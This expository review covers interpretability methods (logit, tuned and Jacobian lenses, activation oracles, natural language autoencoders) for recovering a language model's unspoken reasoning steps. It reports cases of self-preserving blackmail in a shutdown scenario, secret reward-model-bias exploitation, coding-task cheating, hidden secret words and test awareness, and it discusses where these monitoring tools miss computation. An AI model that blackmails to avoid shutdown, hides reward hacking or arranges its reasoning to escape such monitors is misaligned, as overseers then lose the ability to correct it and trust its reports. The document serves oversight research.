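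Patchscopes may also do some of the computation itself, because it puts the activation into a new run, where later layers can process it further. If an activation contains enough information to work out the answer, the description may include the answer even though the original run had not yet computed it. The method can also miss a bridge that is present in a form it can't turn into a name. Liu and colleagues' results are thus evidence against a strict layer-by-layer sequence, at least in Llama, but they don't show that the model skipped the bridges.

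### Editing the first fact

Changing a fact can distinguish two models that look identical. Suppose both answer "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Model A finds the state and then its capital. Model B goes straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", and separately associates Dallas with Texas, so a lens shows "Texas" in both. An overseer edits each model's weights so that it places Dallas in California, then checks that both models answer "California" when asked in several ways which state Dallas is in.

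| Question | Model A, before and after | Model B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Which state is Dallas in? | Texas → California | Texas → California |
| What is the capital of California? | Sacramento → Sacramento | Sacramento → Sacramento |
| What is the capital of the state containing Dallas? | Austin → Sacramento | Austin → Austin |

After the edit, a lens would show "California" in both models, and only the last question distinguishes them. Yang and colleagues point out that if a model recalls complex facts instead of inferring them, correcting the simple facts will never be enough. For instance, an operator who updated a customer's country in model B might find that it still applied the old country's rules.

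Real models may combine both routes, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. Suppose the route through the state carries 40% of the weight and the shortcut carries 60%. Before the edit, both routes lead to "Austin", so its probability is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. After the edit, "Sacramento" has a probability of 0.4 and "Austin" has 0.6. The model's top answer is still "Austin", although a substantial part of its computation depends on the state. An overseer should therefore compare the probabilities as well as the top answers.

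The edit can also lead to the wrong conclusion. If the overseer stores the new fact in a late layer, model A may retrieve "California" too late to retrieve its capital, and so look as if it uses a shortcut. If the overseer makes the edit by further training, model B may acquire a direct link from "Dallas" to "Sacramento", as in Lin and colleagues' experiments, and so look as if it composes the two facts. Swapping the bridge during a single run, as Lindsey and colleagues did, avoids both problems because it doesn't change the weights. If the swap and the edit give the same result, the conclusion is much more reliable than with either alone.

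Seeing "Texas" in the activations is still useful, because it suggests which fact to edit or swap. It also shows that the model had what it needed for the first hop, so if the answer is wrong, the error may be in the second. But the bridge was also visible in model B, in many of the failures that Biran and colleagues studied, and in the models that Zhang and colleagues trained, so seeing it doesn't prove that the model composed the facts.

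A missing bridge is even harder to interpret. Biran and colleagues removed the obvious shortcuts, but their decoder still failed to find the bridge at the end of the first hop in 25–54% of correct answers. In some of those cases the model may have used a shortcut that their filter missed, and in others the decoder may have missed the bridge. The result also depends on the tool, since the tuned lens often shows the answer where the logit lens shows an intermediate step. A missing bridge is better evidence that the model didn't use it if the same tool reliably finds the bridge in similar questions where a swap has shown that the model does.

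In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which intermediate fact to look for because they had written the questions or had a list of such facts. An overseer who wants to know why a model rejected a loan application doesn't have that list.

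## Recovering unspoken steps as words and numbers

An overseer who doesn't know which intermediate fact to look for needs a tool that can suggest one. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, ranks the whole vocabulary for any activation, so it can reveal "spider" even if no one thought to look for it. The logit lens can do this too, but mostly at later layers, and the tuned lens tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate step.

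### How the Jacobian lens works

Like the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens translates each activation before unembedding it, but it bases the translation on what happens when the activation changes slightly. Suppose a researcher adds a small vector δ to the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vector at that position and later ones. At position t′, the shift is approximately

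(∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)) δ.

The part in brackets is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final vector changes with one number in the earlier activation.

The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, because a model can put the same concept to different uses. Strengthening "spider" might favour "8" in a question about legs and "web" in a nature article. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers wanted only what holds across contexts, which is the tendency to say "spider" if the occasion arises. They therefore averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 sequences of ordinary text and over all pairs of positions with t′ no earlier than t:

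J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t).

This gives one matrix per layer, which the researchers compute once for each model. The readout is

JacobianLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens.

According to *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, an outside review that Anthropic requested, most of the lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later tokens. In the review's example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model can retrieve "basketball" as soon as it processes "Jordan", before the word "sport" appears. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word at that point, but it could easily come up later.

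The review also explains why derivatives are less likely than the tuned lens to skip ahead. The tuned lens learns to use any clue to what later layers will compute, whereas a derivative measures the effect of a change too small to trigger much of that computation.

In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe the readout as an expectation over the model's anticipated future outputs. A word at the top of the list could therefore be a step in the computation or just a word the model is about to write, the same ambiguity that Han and colleagues found in answer probes. The layer where the word appears helps to distinguish the two. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readouts made little sense in the first third of the model, showed abstract concepts in the middle, and switched to the next token in the last few layers. But Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they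 located the boundary before those last layers partly after the fact, and that upcoming words sometimes appear in the middle layers too.

### Swapping one step for another

The lens gives each word a direction in activation space, namely that word's row of W_U J_ℓ. To replace "spider" with "ant", the researchers put the two directions side by side in a matrix V and calculate how much of each the activation contains:

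c = V⁺h.

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which allows for directions that are not at right angles. The researchers then exchange the two amounts in c and write the result back:

h′ = h + V(c_swapped − c).

If the activation contains 4 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant", the swap subtracts 3 times the "spider" direction and adds 3 times the "ant" direction. The part of the activation at right angles to both directions stays the same. The researchers make the swap at every token position and let the model finish running.

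This swap changed the model's answer about legs from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues tested similar swaps on 50 two-hop prompts, picking each replacement at random from the same category as the original step. They counted a swap as successful if the model's top answer became the one that fits the replacement. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

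A successful swap of "spider" for "ant" could be misleading if the "spider" direction contained a little of "8" and the "ant" direction a little of "6". The swap would then change the answer directly, without a second step. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers, "8" for "6", and compared the layers at which each kind of swap took effect. If swapping the animals only changed the answer directly, both kinds should take effect at the same depth. Swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, as we would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs.

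The review's author also accepts this as evidence against another explanation. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general sense of "French" with "capital city" to get "Paris", without identifying France first. In that case, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well. When the author and two colleagues reproduced several of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps did work about equally well on some prompts. The control therefore supports two-step reasoning in the Claude models on the whole, but an overseer can't assume that another model reasons in two steps on a particular prompt.

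The swaps also worked much better for some kinds of concept than others. Gurnee and colleagues took prompts that ask different things about the same subject, such as the capital, language and continent of France, and made the same swap in each. The swaps produced the right new answer in 42 of 48 cases for countries, but in none of 48 for number words. Swaps tended to fail where the original concept was only weakly visible in the lens, so the model may store small numbers in a form that these directions don't match, or handle them elsewhere.

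The lens can display numbers. The researchers gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49. At the last token, 21 reached the top of the lens's list at around 71% of the model's depth, 42 at around 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. In patching experiments, the values affected the output at the same depths. According to the review, this evidence is especially convincing because the patching used directions found by averaging activations, without the lens.

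Swapping a word in a model's activations can also change its plan. Sonnet 4.5 continued the line "The soldier marched into the night," with one that ended "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in its activations, the line ended "the morning light". The word before the rhyme changed to suit it. Hanna and Ameisen looked for this kind of backward planning in Qwen-3 and found no strong sign of it over a whole line. The Sonnet 4.5 result is a single example, though, and the change came one word before the rhyme.

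### What the lens leaves out

The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so it can show only concepts that are single tokens. "Blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", and a reader has to recognise the fragment. The researchers tried to fix this by averaging the model's activations just before each of about 12,700 common words, however many tokens each word had. This "template lens" found long words about as reliably as short ones, while the Jacobian lens got much worse as words got longer. But the template lens sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate steps, as the tuned lens does, and someone still has to choose its words in advance.

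Its output is also only a list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could all appear without showing how the model relates them. The review similarly distinguishes finding the variables in a computation from finding the algorithm that connects them, and places the lens in the first group.

The lens can read only a small part of an activation. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from about 25 of the lens's directions at a time and accounted for at most 10% of the variance (a measure of how much the activations differ from one another). This part seems to affect the model's answers more than its size suggests. For 90 two-hop prompts, the researchers built a direction for the unspoken step without using the lens, then split it into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. Swapping the readable part produced the expected new answer in 61% of trials, although that part usually held only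 10–15% of the direction's variance. Swapping the remainder produced the expected answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers also stopped the readable part from changing in response.

For other tasks, the lens misses information that the model demonstrably uses. To continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, a model has to track how many characters are in the line. Sonnet 4.5 was given such a passage and asked for three different things.

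| Request | Line length visible in the lens? | Answer before and after swapping the forties for the sixties |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | No | Breaks the line in the same place |
| Give the length of the line | Yes | 46 → 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | F → S |

Results on 11 passages followed this pattern. The model had the line length available for all three requests, but the lens showed it only when the model had to report the number or do something further with it. The researchers call tasks like the first "automatic" and say they can't predict which tasks will be automatic.

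They also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, over a range of layers, to see which abilities would get worse. With the widest range, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. Performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions from MMLU was essentially unchanged. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it then had less to keep track of internally.

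*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that, in that much older model, the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer in the hundreds or thousands through most layers and in single digits only at the last layer. This is weak evidence about unspoken steps, because the test measured only the rank of the final answer. Gurnee and colleagues had already found that the Jacobian lens is worse than the logit lens or the tuned lens at predicting a model's next token.

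### Auditing models for hidden intentions

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens on models that were behaving badly or had a reason to. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 reads a company's emails and discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and the first part of "blackmail" while the model was reading about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" while it was reading about the shutdown. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional".

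The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. To find out whether this was because it had recognised a test, the researchers removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. According to the review, however, removing those directions could simply stop the model from writing words like "test", and never writing that it is in a test may then change how it reasons.

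Another case came from an audit of Opus 4.5. The model searched the web for interpretability research, and the auditor returned made-up results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented progress instead. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model read the results, which suggests it took them for an attack. From the output alone, it looks like the model was covering up bad news about its developer. The review's author would not otherwise have thought of the attack explanation and counts the case as strong support for using the lens to generate hypotheses.

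The researchers then examined models that others had trained to misbehave. One had learned to satisfy the biases of reward models and hide that it was doing so, like the model that recommended chocolate in soup. "Reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's replies, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared when the researchers applied the lens to a comparison model without this training, or when they applied the logit lens to the trained model.

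Another model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When it was asked for a function to check credit card numbers, with no test to cheat on, the words recovered as its reply began included "fake", "secretly" and "trick". Those recovered from a comparison model were ordinary words about coding. But the suspicious words were already common at an earlier stage of training, when the model had only been trained on documents about cheating and had not yet been rewarded for it. They may partly reflect the content of those documents, so "secretly" is not proof that this particular function hides something. The review also raises the concern that narrow training can keep the training topic active inside a model all the time, which would make these models easier to catch than real ones.

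An alarm based on the lens would also have to beat simpler methods. A reader's comment under the review describes a test of whether the lens could detect when Qwen2.5-7B had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 on new examples, compared with 0.690 for TF-IDF, which reads only the text. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance for calling the lens better.

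### Numbers behind a row of dots

Written reasoning would be least useful to a monitor if it contained only dots. Greenblatt had found that some commercial models answer better when meaningless filler follows the question. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) investigated what a model computes at the filler positions. The researchers used two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and placed dots, numbers or letters in alphabetical order between the question and the answer.

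The filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% on systems of equations, but only from 21% to 24% on sums of two facts, such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. The filler didn't help when it came before the question, and scrambled sequences helped less than regular ones. When a later model, Kimi K2.5, was told not to reason in words and shown examples with filler, it produced filler itself in 71% of attempts and answered more accurately on those.

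To recover the unspoken steps, the researchers used a procedure that needs no training and no knowledge of the correct values:

1. Run the model and save the activation at every layer and every filler token.
2. Apply the logit lens to the second half of the layers. From each token's probability, subtract its average over all the examples, which removes tokens that score highly whatever the question.
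3. Add up what is left across layers and positions, and keep the 50 tokens with the highest totals.
4. Give this list to another language model, the judge, without the question or the answer, and ask what numbers or concepts the first model was reasoning about.

The table shows how often this recovered the right values on questions the models answered correctly. For sums of two facts, both recovered values had to be right.

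| Task | Model | In the top two tokens, no judge | In the top two guesses of the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| A letter from an unstated name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| A letter from an unstated name | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
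| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

The judge may be doing some of the reasoning itself. On DeepSeek's sums of two facts, its accuracy fell from 82.3% to 36.4% when the researchers removed everything but numbers from the list, so it had been relying on words such as the names of elements. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, it still scored 39.2%. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge selects among candidates in the list, but the 39.2% is some evidence that it can sometimes infer 74 from the word "tungsten". The equations are a cleaner test because they contain only made-up variable names and random numbers. The judge added almost nothing there, and the procedure still found the hidden value more than 80% of the time.

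The steps appeared in a sensible order. In sums of two facts, the first number was most visible at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the total in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek answered wrongly, both numbers were still visible but the correct total was not. The researchers conclude that the model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them. This diagnosis is more useful to an overseer than a wrong answer alone, because it suggests that correcting the model's facts wouldn't help. The two visible numbers are the evidence that retrieval worked, while the missing total adds little by itself. The researchers looked only for the correct total, which we wouldn't expect to see just before a model writes a different number. It would also be missing whether the model added wrongly or never added at all.

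To test whether the model uses the information it stores at the dots, the researchers copied that information from one question to another. A transformer stores information about each position in its KV cache, which attention uses at later positions. The researchers paired questions that add the same number to different facts, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93 and another person's age plus 93, and replaced the first question's cache with the second's only at the dots. With 100 dots, the second question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

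It became the model's actual answer only 13% of the time, perhaps because the model could still read the original question. The transplant therefore shows that the model uses information in the dots, but not that it depends on them entirely. In sums of two facts with 50 dots, transplanting just the 12 positions where the first number was most often visible had 93% of the effect of transplanting the whole region. Transplanting the other 41 positions had very little effect.

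### Models built to reason without text

Some developers train models to do their intermediate reasoning in vectors from the start. One method, CODI, trains a model to replace its written chain of thought with a fixed number of "latent thoughts", which are vectors that the model passes back to itself without turning them into words. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a small three-layer model this way on problems of the form

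s_t = s_(t−1) x_t + 1 (mod 50),

where s₁ = x₁ and "mod 50" means keeping the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 6, 9 and 4, the intermediate result is 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5, and the answer is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. The model had six latent thoughts in which to work.

On problems of this length, the logit lens found the intermediate result at all six latent thoughts. Blocking attention showed that the answer could draw on any one of the first four, but not on either of the last two alone. The result was therefore still readable in the last two when the model no longer seemed to need them for it. With one more step, both intermediate results were visible. With four or more steps, including problems with 31, only the last one or two were visible, even when the model was allowed up to 20 latent thoughts.

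The arithmetic helps explain what happened to the earlier steps. Multiplying by 10 and taking the remainder after division by 50 can give only five results, so most of what came before no longer matters. A model can often get the answer from the last few inputs and a rough summary of the rest. This doesn't work when the divisor is a prime such as 41, because multiplication then loses no information. With prime divisors, accuracy dropped sharply and none of the intermediate results was visible. An overseer who sees only the last step of a long calculation may therefore be seeing all that the model computed, so the lens has not necessarily missed a full chain.

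Looped transformers pass their activations through the same layers several times before answering. *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) studied small ones that had learned invented facts and had to follow chains that could run to a dozen or more relations. Linear probes detected the entities along the chain in the right order as the loops went on.

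In a model with six loops, the researchers then changed one entity partway along a ten-step chain. In a single token's activation, they replaced only the component their probe used to identify entities with the same component from a chain that had reached a different entity. The model's final answer changed to the one that follows from the new entity in 79.1–98.6% of cases, depending on the loop. At the first loop, random changes of the same size had the same effect 51% of the time, so the result there is weaker evidence. At the later loops, the replacements worked more often than random changes by at least 67 percentage points.

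They also took the replacement from chains that had reached the same entity by a different route. The original answer survived in more than 99.5% of cases, so the later computation depended on which entity the model had reached and hardly at all on how. This makes a decoded step useful for predicting what comes next, but it also means that each step is itself a conclusion, and reading it doesn't reveal the steps before it. Earlier entities stayed readable after later ones appeared in the model with a fixed number of loops, but they faded in a version trained with a varying number, so an overseer who looked only near the end would miss them.

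Training also affects when a step becomes readable. In a separate experiment with single facts, Massoli and colleagues found that models that had memorised more facts needed more loops to make each one readable. Training a model to answer after every loop made the facts readable almost immediately. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that researchers have also applied the Jacobian lens to looped transformers. The review warns that the activations of models with much more training in wordless reasoning could drift away from anything that corresponds to words, so such lenses may work less well on those models.

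### From known steps to open-ended work

The tasks in these experiments suit the tools because each has a few separate steps, most steps have short names, and the researchers knew the right values when they scored the results. Brauer and colleagues limit their claims to tasks of this kind and to models that are not trying to hide anything. There may be no single word for an intention to deceive, and they leave open whether a model could learn to spread out its computation so that their procedure would miss it.

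Without an answer key, the amount of output becomes a problem. Ten words at each of 25 layers, for every token in a 2,000-token transcript, make 500,000 entries. An overseer who already suspects blackmail can probably find "leverage" somewhere among them, whatever the model was doing. Choosing the words in advance and counting them in a comparison model, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the model that cheated on coding tasks, reduces this risk. But choosing the words requires a guess about what is wrong, and an overseer may be reading the lens to get that guess.

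Another language model can do the first reading. Gurnee and colleagues gave the lens to an automated auditing agent, and the review describes the results as promising but noisy. The lens did moderately better than a more expensive method that breaks activations into features, but it was much worse at explaining why a model had switched languages or cheated on a task. The review suggests that a word like "reward" is too ambiguous to point clearly to cheating. It recommends running the lens early in an investigation, treating the results as some evidence, and confirming them with other methods.

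The rejected loan application may be a harder case than any of these. Sorting applications into "approve" and "reject" resembles the classification tasks that the model could still do after the researchers removed the lens's strongest directions. If a model has learned to mark down certain postcodes as routinely as it learned to wrap lines, the lens might not show it. If "neighbourhood" appears just before the decision, the overseer can swap or remove it and see whether the decision changes. If it doesn't appear, the overseer has learned little and would do better to change the postcode in the application and run the model again.

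## Descriptions of activations in plain language

For a rejected loan application, the Jacobian lens could at best list words such as "neighbourhood" and "reject", while a sentence could express how they are connected. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders both use a language model to describe activations in sentences, but the descriptions can include made-up details.

### Asking an activation oracle

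An activation oracle answers questions about activations placed in its prompt. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle by further training a copy of the model they wanted to read. The oracle's prompt contains a row of placeholder tokens, one for each activation, and a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

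h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖.

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, so the added vector is as long as the existing one. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the oracle generates its answer.

The oracles learned from about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about the instructions a model was following, such as what tone to take. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text or predicted up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. The training did not reward oracles for describing how a model gets from a question to an answer, so an oracle could only do that by generalising.

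The oracles generalised to some new tasks. In one test, Gemma models gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never wrote it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read the model's internals. When a Llama model followed hidden instructions, the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of this kind. But on one of the three secret-keeping tests, a method that only prompted the model did better than the oracle.

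Secret words and hidden instructions are things a model acts on, not steps in its reasoning. Even a model's next answer can be hard for an oracle to read. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports an AUROC of 0.55 for predicting, from the tokens immediately before the answer, whether a model was about to answer A or B. On arithmetic problems without written reasoning, the oracle made up numbers regardless of the problem. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and found that the oracles often gave wrong answers instead of doing so.

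### When an oracle leaves something out

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the suspect model itself could make the oracle less reliable. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained oracles on activations from different versions. The table shows how well the oracles identified the hidden word when the suspect model gave hints about it and had no other fine-tuning.

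| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

A plausible reason is that the hidden word influenced the activations throughout the third oracle's training but was never part of a correct answer, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

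The information still reached the oracle. A linear probe on one of its late layers identified the hidden word far more often than the 20% expected by chance. The probe may have recognised which model the activations came from rather than the word itself, a problem Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge for similar probes on the suspect models. When they removed the oracle's additional training from layers 18 to 23 only, the correct word became more likely again. The oracle's failures did depend on the word it was trained on. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on "leaf" and another trained on "moon" each mostly missed their own word.

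The effect was smaller when the suspect models refused to give hints, because all the oracles did worse. The study also covers only one base model and five words. Still, an auditor who gets no useful answer from an oracle can't conclude that the model doesn't represent the information.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, and an auditor has to know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid both requirements. They train two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description d. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces a vector R(d). Training tries to minimise the reconstruction loss,

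L = average of ‖h − R(d)‖²,

over many activations. The reconstructor learns to produce vectors closer to h, and reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make this possible.

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

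The loss doesn't require descriptions to be readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a model might be considering at each point in a text, and trained the verbalizer on those summaries. They then penalised it for moving too far from that style. They also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. This barely affected the reconstructions, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

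### Editing the description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the autoencoder on the couplet about the carrot. Claude Opus 4.6 ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that description. They reconstructed one activation from the original description and another from the edited one, then added a scaled copy of the difference to the model's activation at the line break. This redirected the ending about half the time. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

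The edit shows that something in the description could influence the output, but it is weak evidence of a plan to rhyme. "Mouse" and "house" appeared about equally often, and neither rhymes with "grab it". The researchers acknowledge that the added vector could simply have made words from the edited description more likely.

A second experiment avoids that problem. The user asked for an odd number, but a formula in the model's instructions rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of the activation at a single token and again added the resulting difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector, although the edit contained no instruction to write one. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the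 prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

The clearest example of a recovered step comes from a test with a rigged calculator. Opus 4.6 had to use the calculator for a sum whose answer was 491, but it returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and later returned to that answer. An attribution graph provided evidence that this earlier result affected the reply. Both numbers contributed, but 491 had more influence. The descriptions mentioned deception only when the model wrote 491, so the researchers think it noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

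### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Anthropic's announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* calls an explanation of an activation "good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction". Šekrst and Geld object that a description can pass this test without being a good explanation. In their example, a description states that an activation responds to apologetic words and that its purpose is to make bad news sound gentler. The mention of apologetic words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the stated purpose, or replacing it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only if the new wording changed the reconstruction.

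The formula allows this because L depends on the description only through R(d), so two descriptions that lead to the same vector get the same score, even if one is true and the other false. For the loan application, "an applicant from a poor neighbourhood" might identify the activation. But an investigator needs to check whether the model is rejecting the application because of the neighbourhood, and the reconstruction score doesn't measure that.

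Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use descriptions to suggest hypotheses, then test these with steering, attribution graphs or a search of the training data rather than treating the score as proof. Šekrst and Geld agree that such tests can support an explanation, but say that the evidence then comes from the test and not from the reconstruction. They suggest a routine check with the autoencoder itself, in which an auditor edits the part of a description that explains what the activation does and sees whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the auditor should mark the explanation as unverified. If it does, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

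This check can seem to confirm a wrong explanation, because steering towards a word may produce that word anyway, as the "mouse" experiment suggests. Edits that don't name the expected output, such as changing "reward" to "penalty", are a better test. Šekrst and Geld point out that even these edits don't show whether the activation represents just the instructions or a belief about the reward. An overseer who only wants to predict the model's answer may not need to know which.

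Šekrst and Geld also argue that auditors most need independent checks for hidden goals and strategic deception, but such checks are hardest to get there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they looked for signs that Opus 4.6 knew it was in a test. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven on which the model never wrote that it suspected a test. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate, and steering the model towards recognising a test raised it. These results suggest that the autoencoder detects something related to being in a test, but Šekrst and Geld note that this could be the artificial style of the prompts rather than the model's belief that it is being tested.

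### Themes, details and hidden words

The descriptions often get facts about the text wrong, and auditors can check for these errors by reading the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. These findings cover only claims about the text, so claims about the model's reasoning may have a different error rate.

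Still, the descriptions do depend on the activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this with word analogies of the form "king − man + woman". Their autoencoders had never trained on such combinations, yet 80–87% of the descriptions included the expected word, here "queen", and almost none mentioned the subtracted word, here "man".

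Blasi Núñez and colleagues also used the autoencoder to describe the difference between a model's activations before and after it learned to hide a secret word. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models they tested. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, so the autoencoder was detecting what the model had learned in training, not a step towards any particular reply.

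Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' best auditing result came from a model that exploited known biases in reward models. An auditing agent with the autoencoder could discover this without seeing the training data, while an agent with a tool that broke activations into features could not do so reliably. The autoencoder helped the agent recognise the common cause of the model's behaviours, but it did not help the agent find significantly more of them. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the suspect model, so its descriptions may draw on what it had already learned about the biases.

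### What one layer misses

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested what these descriptions add to an audit of Qwen3-8B. They trained a standard autoencoder only on activations from layer 24. For six of the 20 models with a secret word, its descriptions revealed the word more reliably when they gave it an activation from an earlier layer. It also described a concept added at layer 12 better when given activations from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24.

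Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found something similar in the model with reward-model biases. Descriptions from an autoencoder just before the model's midpoint mentioned the biases as a general phenomenon, while those from one two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual examples. An auditor who used only the later autoencoder could have missed what connected the examples.

To address this, Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from layers 8 to 35 while still having the reconstructor reproduce layer 24. This version recovered more secret words from the six difficult models and roughly matched or beat the standard version on the other tests. Rewarding true statements in a short final stage of training also made claims about the text more accurate, but rewarding true statements throughout training made the descriptions vague.

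The best place to read activations also depended on what the researchers were looking for. Descriptions of activations from the start of the reply revealed the secret word most often, so averaging over a longer stretch of text hid it. When Qwen invented a fact because a tool was broken, signs of this appeared throughout the made-up text, and averaging over that text made them easier to detect.

### Whether the descriptions recover steps

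Bazzani and Mossing's most direct test of reasoning used competition maths problems that Qwen had to answer immediately. A judge model checked whether the descriptions mentioned a plausible method, such as a particular formula. The score rose during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, then fell, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Better reconstructions can therefore come with less information about how the model might have solved a problem. The score can also overstate how much the descriptions reveal, because a plausible method may not be the one the model used.

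Another test was whether the descriptions could help determine if a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. To establish whether it had, the researchers removed the hint and checked whether Qwen then answered correctly. The descriptions became more useful for this early in training, but neither further training nor any of the changes to the autoencoder helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes found some information of this kind in other models, so the autoencoder may be missing some of what the activations contain.

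*Would this change your answer?* tested whether these tools help explain mistakes that nobody planted. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a tool that broke activations into features than with the transcript alone.

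The tools usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour it affected. But the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. On current evidence, both oracles and autoencoders mostly recover themes and conclusions, and occasionally an intermediate result. If a description of Gemma's activations had mentioned "max", "min" and the wrong range, an investigator would still have had to rename the parameters to find out that they caused the mistake.

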